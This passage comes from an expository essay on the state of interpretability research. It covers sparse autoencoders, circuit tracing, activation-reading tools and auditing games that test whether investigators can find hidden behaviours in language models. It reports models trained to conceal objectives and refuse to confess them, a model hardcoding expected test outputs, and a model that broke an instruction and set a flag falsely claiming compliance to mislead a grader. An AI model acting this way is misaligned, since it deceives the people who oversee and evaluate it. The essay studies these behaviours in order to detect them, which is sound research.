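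The penalty also lowers the estimated strength of each feature. Suppose only one feature is present, its true strength is 10, and $\lambda$ is 1. The autoencoder minimises $(10 - f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the estimated strength, and the minimum is at $f = 9.5$. It underestimates other features by the same 0.5 and misses any feature weaker than 0.5. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a gated version that reduces this bias by detecting whether a feature is present separately from estimating its strength.

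### Which neurons Transluce suppressed

Transluce's work on the 9.11 error used the network's own neurons instead of learned features. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to describe each one in English in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

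These descriptions make the neurons searchable, so Transluce could find the ones for dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Suppressing those neurons corrected the answer. Since the question and the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the neurons contributed to the error.

A corrected answer does not show that the model now reads the numbers as decimals, because it could also get 9.11 against 9.9 right by preferring the number with fewer digits. Asking it to compare 9.91 and 9.2 can help distinguish these explanations. Since 9.91 is larger as a decimal and later as a Bible verse, the model probably answered correctly before, but it would now get the answer wrong if it preferred shorter numbers. A convincing test needs many pairs of both types and a control that suppresses the same number of unrelated neurons.

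### Tracing an answer step by step

A researcher can know which neurons are active without knowing how one affects another. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace some of the steps between a prompt and an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

They first train a large set of features to imitate the network's multi-layer perceptrons, the parts that process each token separately. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. For a particular prompt, the researchers then hold the attention weights fixed at the values the original model used, and add correction terms wherever the imitation is wrong. With these adjustments, the total input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier parts of the network:

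$$\text{input to } t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active an earlier feature $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features about Texas, 2 from features about capitals and 1 from a correction term, then the sixth of its input that comes from the correction term is unexplained.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The software removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers sort them into groups by hand.

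Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that it used the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

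Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The cases they published are the successes, and even in those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Most of their examples involve short prompts, so the share would probably be lower for long investigations like those in the Hugging Face agents' transcripts.

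The replacement features also imitate the original model imperfectly. Without the corrections for individual prompts, the best set for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. That test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the method on a simpler task, in which GPT-2 Small reads that an event lasted from, for example, 1732 to 17__ and must fill in a later year. Goodfire measured 59% agreement on tokens, consistent with Anthropic's result.

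Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect it mainly affected attention, which the graph can't explain.

The corrections make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, but the two could still compute it differently, so experiments on the original model are essential. Some of these experiments are less informative than they look, because the researchers' procedure for changing a feature fixes the activations in earlier layers, and effects within those layers therefore agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues rightly give most weight to whether the model's final answer changes.

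When the graphs work, an experienced researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within an hour or two, though testing it can take longer. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that in a safety audit their method would very likely miss the important computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

### Why sparse autoencoders lost favour

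Sparse autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. Those that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 accounted for at least 65% of the variance. But a more accurate reconstruction isn't necessarily a better explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on artificial activations built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

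Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers test whether the features a tool recovers are useful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in requests unlike those used in training. The team therefore gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could also match sparse autoencoders at tasks where the autoencoders had first seemed promising, such as spotting mislabelled or low-quality data. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. It added that newer autoencoders with lower reconstruction error were not reliably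 better at such tasks.

The probe's better performance isn't very surprising, because it uses the original activations, while a classifier built on an autoencoder's features can't use whatever the autoencoder discarded. The comparison also favours the probe because the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. OpenAI's researchers had no label for a toxic persona when their autoencoder found a feature for one, although Soligo and colleagues found a similar direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting average activations. The negative results therefore count more against using sparse autoencoders as detectors than against using them to generate hypotheses.

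Work on them continues. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a new version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. But expectations have changed. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his Google DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

### Asking another model to read the activations

The output of both sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs takes an expert to interpret. Newer tools train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each one, scaled to the same length:

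$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" follows. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some it describes the system prompt that produced the activations, in some it answers a yes-or-no question about the text, and in others it predicts the words that came before or after.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on auditing games, in which researchers hide something in a model for others to find. When the secret was a word that the model's outputs hinted at but never included, the oracle identified it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The gap was smaller on a task with secret instructions, 59% to 52%. The oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods used procedures tuned for each task.

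*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may get an answer right by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then using that text, as any reader could. If a film review was obviously hostile, an oracle that correctly reports hostility may have revealed nothing about the model's computation. This objection is weaker for the secret-word result, because the word never appeared in the text.

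Natural-language autoencoders don't need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

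$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ the average one. A score of 0 means the text was no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Initial training on summaries of the input gave between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

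The reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, and many of their details are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated a claim that the passage cited a particular chronicle, which the passage did not mention. Such false claims were common, and training did not make them much rarer. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the paragraphs for recurring themes. They could check claims about the input against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

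The researchers could still test whether a description was related to what the model did. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's paragraphs for the end of that line suggested a plan to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the paragraphs, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the two activations to the model. It then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in odd sentences, so the paragraphs had captured part of the plan.

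### A training fault found by reading activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. It still did so when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, which ruled out the word "vodka" as the trigger. The verbalizer's paragraphs referred to Russian well before that word appeared, as though the model had inferred that the user's first language was "really" Russian. Conversations that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish showed the same pattern.

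The researchers therefore suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This explanation accounts for the strange early guesses about the user, and the search could have shown it to be wrong. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test it more directly.

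The method can also suggest motives that a model doesn't write down, which matters more as chains of thought become less reliable. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a piece of code despite an instruction not to, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The verbalizer described this as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's own output never mentioned.

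Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them referred to an evaluation. This rule could easily produce false alarms. If descriptions mentioned a test by mistake at just 1% of tokens, the share of ordinary transcripts counted would be

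$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The rate in real conversations was low but not zero, so mistakes must be rarer than that. The measure also fell when the researchers made a test more realistic. The measure therefore seems to track something about suspicion, even if a single sentence such as "this is a safety evaluation context" isn't a literal record of what the model was thinking.

### How little of the activation can be put into words

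In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic estimated how much of a model's activations relates to things it could say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

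$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token probabilities gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few such words can describe.

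The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer. When the researchers isolated the model's representation of a single concept, a median of 6 to 7% of it lay in the J-space, but that small part affected what the model reported much more than the rest did. They asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Changing only the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large change to the rest of the representation did so in 5%.

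These results make every figure for variance explained harder to interpret, because a description that accounts for 80% of the variance could omit the 7% that determines an answer. But according to Anthropic's summary of the work, the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. A habit such as mentioning goblins might come from automatic processing that these word lists don't capture. The method also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network.

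### Four findings and the checks they failed

Some interpretability findings have been wrong for reasons other than incomplete coverage. One of the best-known cases involves saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier's decision. They often look convincing, for example when they highlight a bird and not the branch it sits on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that showed what the network had learned should have changed beyond recognition. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely did. These methods were largely tracing edges, which can look like an explanation because a bird's outline seems a good reason to classify an image as a bird, whatever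 the network has learned.

Another case concerns where language models store facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues corrupted the name of a subject in a prompt, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brought back the right answer. This pointed to the middle layers. Editing weights there changed what the model stated about the subject, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested edits to other layers too. These often worked just as well, and the tracing results were almost no guide to which layer was best to edit. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can override a fact, but the fact may be stored somewhere else.

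In 2025 Heap and colleagues ran a check on sparse autoencoders similar to the one on saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and automated scoring rated many of the resulting features about as easy to name as those from trained models. This is possible because text has patterns of its own. Even in a random network, the word "Tuesday" starts from the same embedding every time, so an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature in a network that has learned nothing about days. A feature with a sensible name is therefore poor evidence of a learned mechanism. The evidence for the toxic persona feature is stronger, because OpenAI's researchers also showed that strengthening and weakening it changed the model's behaviour.

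Experiments on a network's behaviour can still leave more than one explanation possible. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for circuits, which are subsets of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found several incompatible ones in the same network. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation.

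A network could compute the function as "at least one input is true, and not both" or as "the first is true without the second, or the second without the first". Both rules give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so testing the answers can't show which one the network uses. A network with more neurons than it needs may contain parts that fit each rule. An engineer who removes one circuit to stop a behaviour may then find that another still produces it. The parallel routes from Dallas to Austin suggest that large models have the same problem, though nobody can search a large model exhaustively to check.

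### Whether the failures count against the field

A common reply is that young sciences improve through these checks. This reply is more persuasive because many of the critics had helped develop the methods. Seven of the eight people who wrote Google DeepMind's negative report had worked on the gated sparse autoencoder a year earlier. Kantamneni, who led the critical paper on probing, later helped develop natural-language autoencoders, which the team tested for false claims from the start.

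The checks took time, however. Researchers introduced guided backpropagation in 2014 and learned about its problem with random weights four years later. The claim about where facts are stored lasted about a year, and the use of nameable features as evidence in language models lasted about two. In the meantime, anyone who used these findings to explain an unexpected behaviour could have been confidently wrong. Researchers have had less time to check the recent results from oracles and natural-language autoencoders.

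Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, offers a different defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), arguing that the field has already led to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising a network to design an image classifier that beat the best of its time. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to the attention-based design. Potts also credits fundamental improvements to close study of attention sinks and of how models represent word order.

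These are real successes, but they mostly show that studying networks helps people build better ones. A technique can work well even when the explanation for it is wrong, as happened with batch normalization. Potts also argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, but the tiny networks in Méloux's experiments had all those advantages and several explanations still fit them.

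Potts is more cautious about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story there. His example was GPT-4o's sycophancy. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis and fixed it through training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or used activations to warn of the problem. The language-switching fault in Opus 4.6 comes closer to what he wanted, because reading the activations led researchers to faulty training data before the model's release. But it was a fairly easy case, since anyone could see which language the model was using and the researchers had the training data to search.

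## Tests in which the cause is known or can be checked

Reading activations led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty data behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers, but one success can't show how often the method leads to the wrong data or to nothing. To measure its failure rate, researchers need cases they picked before knowing whether the method would work, and a way to check its results that doesn't depend on the method itself.

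Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. They can also collect strange behaviour that nobody planted and check each proposed cause by changing the prompt. Interpretability tools have often helped with planted behaviour, but they made no difference in a large test on unplanted behaviour in August 2026.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that designs its own experiments to work out what the parts of a network do. They found important limitations in scoring the agent by whether it reproduced explanations that experts had already published. Several published explanations have also failed later checks, so an agent that disagreed with one might be right.

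### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a language model to pursue high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during reinforcement learning, and not to admit that this was its objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model in an auditing game.

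*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one successful approach, which was to examine which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. Marks's team also introduced a method that needs no access to activations. The investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, because the model may reveal things there that it has learned not to reveal in its own answers.

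Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game also covered only one model with one objective. People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, so it is hard to find out which tools helped the teams succeed.

### AuditBench

In February 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues addressed both problems by using an AI agent as the investigator and giving it many more models to investigate. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

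The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised disclosure. With 14 behaviours, this made $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

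The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
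| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. On average, the five tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and on examples of concealment. For that group, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate stayed at about 34% when the models had learned from conversations instead, and the investigator did slightly worse with these tools when the models had received the stricter training against confession. Activation oracles were among the strongest of the five, while sparse autoencoders helped little with any group.

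The investigator could find flattery and self-promotion just by chatting with the model, because they appeared in ordinary answers. Behaviours with a narrow trigger were harder to find. In ordinary chat, the investigator rarely noticed that the model gave Anthropic's researchers special treatment, and tools that use activations didn't help. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

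The training affected the success rate at least as much as the behaviour did. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group but 22.2% for the hardest, the models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group best resembles a model that has learned to conceal something without anyone planting it.

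A tool could also produce good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less help to use such tools.

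These rates also overstate success in one respect, because a developer with a list of ten suspected behaviours, one of them real, would still have to work out which one.

### How planting changes the test

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that a model picks up by accident, because training on thousands of examples of one habit may leave traces throughout the model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted the habits in models with about a billion weights, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often whatever the method. Any difference in how easily a tool found a habit should then come mostly from how the model had learned it.

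An investigator using activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models that the researchers had trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% in the most realistic version, where the researchers worked the habit into one stage of a model's original fine-tuning data. The best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the habit, and a developer facing a real surprise may not have such a version.

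Another problem with planted behaviour is that the investigator may learn the answer just by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to give a false one. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

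| Information given to the investigator | Model explains its true rule | No explanation | Model gives a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and a sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

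When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation was the most useful information available. When it didn't, the only tools that reliably helped were ones based on gradients, including relevance patching. In its simplest form, this kind of tool takes the difference $\Delta$ between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and measures how sensitive it is to the embedding $e_t$ of each token that states fact $j$:

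$$s_j = \sum_{t \in j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

Suppose a model is told that a car is red, but its decision rule ignores colour. Its activations will still represent "red", so a tool that describes activations will report colour as prominently as price. The gradient for colour should be close to zero, because changing the colour wouldn't change the decision. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2.3% of the variation in scores from sparse autoencoders and other tools that don't isolate what affects the decision.

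Accuracy still rose by only 3 to 5 points, in a model with two billion weights and a short list of rules.

### Finding the causes of behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers studying natural behaviour have to find it before they can establish its cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that automates both steps. It first gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 answers to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question to test whether an answer shows that behaviour, and the question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation.

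An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour appears. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the system discards investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script for an animation. The script included this function:

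`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, such as 2 to 9. It usually worked through the individual steps correctly and then contradicted them in its summary.

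The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, because they suggest the limits of a range. When it replaced them with "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Gemma was wrong about 17% of the time when only "max" was renamed and about 7% when only "min" was, so the mistake depended mainly on having both names together. The names "upper" and "lower" produced it 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, which ruled out the animation as the cause. Adding a comment that stated what the two numbers did reduced the error rate only to 73%.

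This is a very good input-level explanation. It came from an experiment that could have failed, it rules out several alternatives, and it predicts how Gemma will respond to new names. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test, and they explicitly exclude the computation inside the model and the training data behind it. Nobody has shown where in Gemma the names override the arithmetic.

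The system can also catch misleading chains of thought. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

An investigation cost one to two dollars in fees for the Claude models, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Others can reuse the system. The 2026 paper *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* applied it to a newer Qwen model.

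### Three tools that made no difference

Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they left out claims where the change fell in between.

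The wide gap protects the results from chance. If a behaviour appears half the time, the difference between two rates measured on 30 answers each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 points. A change of 15 points could easily be noise, but a change of 50 is almost four standard errors.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

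| Information about Gemma-3-27B | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any score, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and with different limits on tool use. They also had another model spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success. Their team included people who had helped develop two of the tools, so hostility to interpretability probably doesn't explain the results.

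The tools changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's predictions, but the helpful and harmful changes roughly cancelled out. In one harmful case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied a default value from the description of a different tool. Opus identified this source when it didn't have the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions. With those descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, Opus instead attributed the choice to xQc's fame and predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter.

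The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that an edit would change, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a model check the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The model found an explicit statement of cause for 3 of them, or 0.6%.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that much of an edit's influence passed through tokens in the question and filler tokens, rather than through the meaningful words of the answer. Investigators may therefore be looking at the wrong tokens, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because giving Opus the description of every token in short conversations didn't help either.

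### Why the tools helped with planted behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviour gives these tools an unusual advantage. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, that word is active inside it even when nothing in the conversation refers to it. An investigator can succeed by listing the concepts in the activations and picking out any that are unrelated to the conversation. But the names that made Gemma misread the function were already in the prompt, so finding "max" and "min" in the activations added nothing. The investigator needed to know whether those names had caused the mistake, and these tools don't show that.

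The two kinds of test also differ in what the investigator knows at the start. In an auditing game, it doesn't know what is wrong with the model, so even a vague hint can help. In the test on natural behaviour, it already knows the behaviour and the suspected cause, and only has to judge whether they are connected. Many researchers defend natural-language autoencoders by arguing that a tool could be good at suggesting causes but bad at confirming them.

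To test this defence, Karvonen and colleagues took four published successes of the natural-language autoencoder and described the behaviour in each to older Claude models, without giving the cause. For the Russian answers, Opus 4.1 included mismatched training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. In all four cases, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The autoencoder may still have saved time for the researchers who used it or made them more confident, but they could probably have thought of the cause without it.

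I don't think the negative result applies to interpretability in general. All three tools describe activations, and *Pando* found that such descriptions helped little even with planted rules, while gradients did help. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients, and they acknowledge that finding causes may require access to the weights or to the circuits that connect activations. They also excluded steering and other experiments on activations, which have produced some of the best evidence about mechanisms, including the evidence for the toxic persona.

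They also admit that anyone who can prompt the model could run the edit and wouldn't need a tool. Interpretability matters most where no clean edit exists, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The experiments on natural behaviour can't show how the tools perform in such cases. But if a tool can't identify a cause that researchers are able to check, its answers deserve less trust where no check is possible.

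*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a competition that may provide a different test on natural behaviour. Entrants will have to judge whether a model that solved an olympiad maths problem would also solve altered versions of it. In early trials, a probe on the activations was right 58% of the time (with a margin of error of about 8 points), and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (about 10 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe may have been no better than guessing.

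### The behaviours that the filters removed

CHIVE's success with cases like Gemma's mistake doesn't mean that most strange behaviour has such a clear cause. The investigations of Gemma produced 4,433 claims, and Karvonen and colleagues used 1,294 of them in the main test. They removed the other 71%, mostly in a step that required a concrete cause and also evened out the numbers of true and false claims. They also removed 204 claims after repeating the experiments, and 139 because the edit had changed several things at once. The tools didn't help on the full set either.

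Many of the discarded claims concerned unstable behaviour. In a typical example, small changes to a prompt switch the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such cases because they didn't expect that anyone could predict them from a property of the model that people can currently describe. This is reasonable in a test of tools, which needs questions with answers. But the test therefore can't show what proportion of unexpected behaviour people can explain, and it leaves out some of the cases that are hardest to reconcile with the belief that engineers will always find the cause.

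The screening also required a behaviour to appear in at least 30% of answers, because rarer behaviour is hard to measure with 30 samples. A dangerous behaviour that appears once in a thousand conversations would never reach the investigator. More capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. The largest model in the study, Qwen3.5-397B, contributed 1,076 claims to the final set, compared with 1,497 for Qwen3-8B from the same prompts.

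Behaviour without a clear cause can still follow a pattern. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and then tested it on new ones. On the claims with the vaguest causes, it scored 0.848, slightly better than Opus 4.8's 0.822. It didn't seem to rely on special knowledge of itself, because a Llama model trained on the same sort of data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Both models had apparently learned regularities in Qwen's responses to edits, which neither the investigating agent nor the researchers had managed to describe.

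## Whether a general theory is coming, and limits in principle

Researchers have mostly explained unexpected behaviour one case at a time, and knowing what causes glitch tokens does little to explain the goblins. A general theory of how networks learn might make each new case easier to explain. In April 2026 Simon and 13 colleagues argued that such a theory is emerging. Others have proved that certain kinds of explanation are impossible or would take far too long to find. Both arguments are mostly about other questions, so applying them to a single odd behaviour takes some work.

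### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the theory learning mechanics, after the branches of physics called mechanics. Developers choose the rule that updates the weights, whereas physicists had to work out the equations of motion from observation. They think a theory is hard to develop because neural networks are complex, not because their workings are hidden. The architecture, the data and the training rule interact in nonlinear ways across billions of weights, and nobody has found a simple description of the data.

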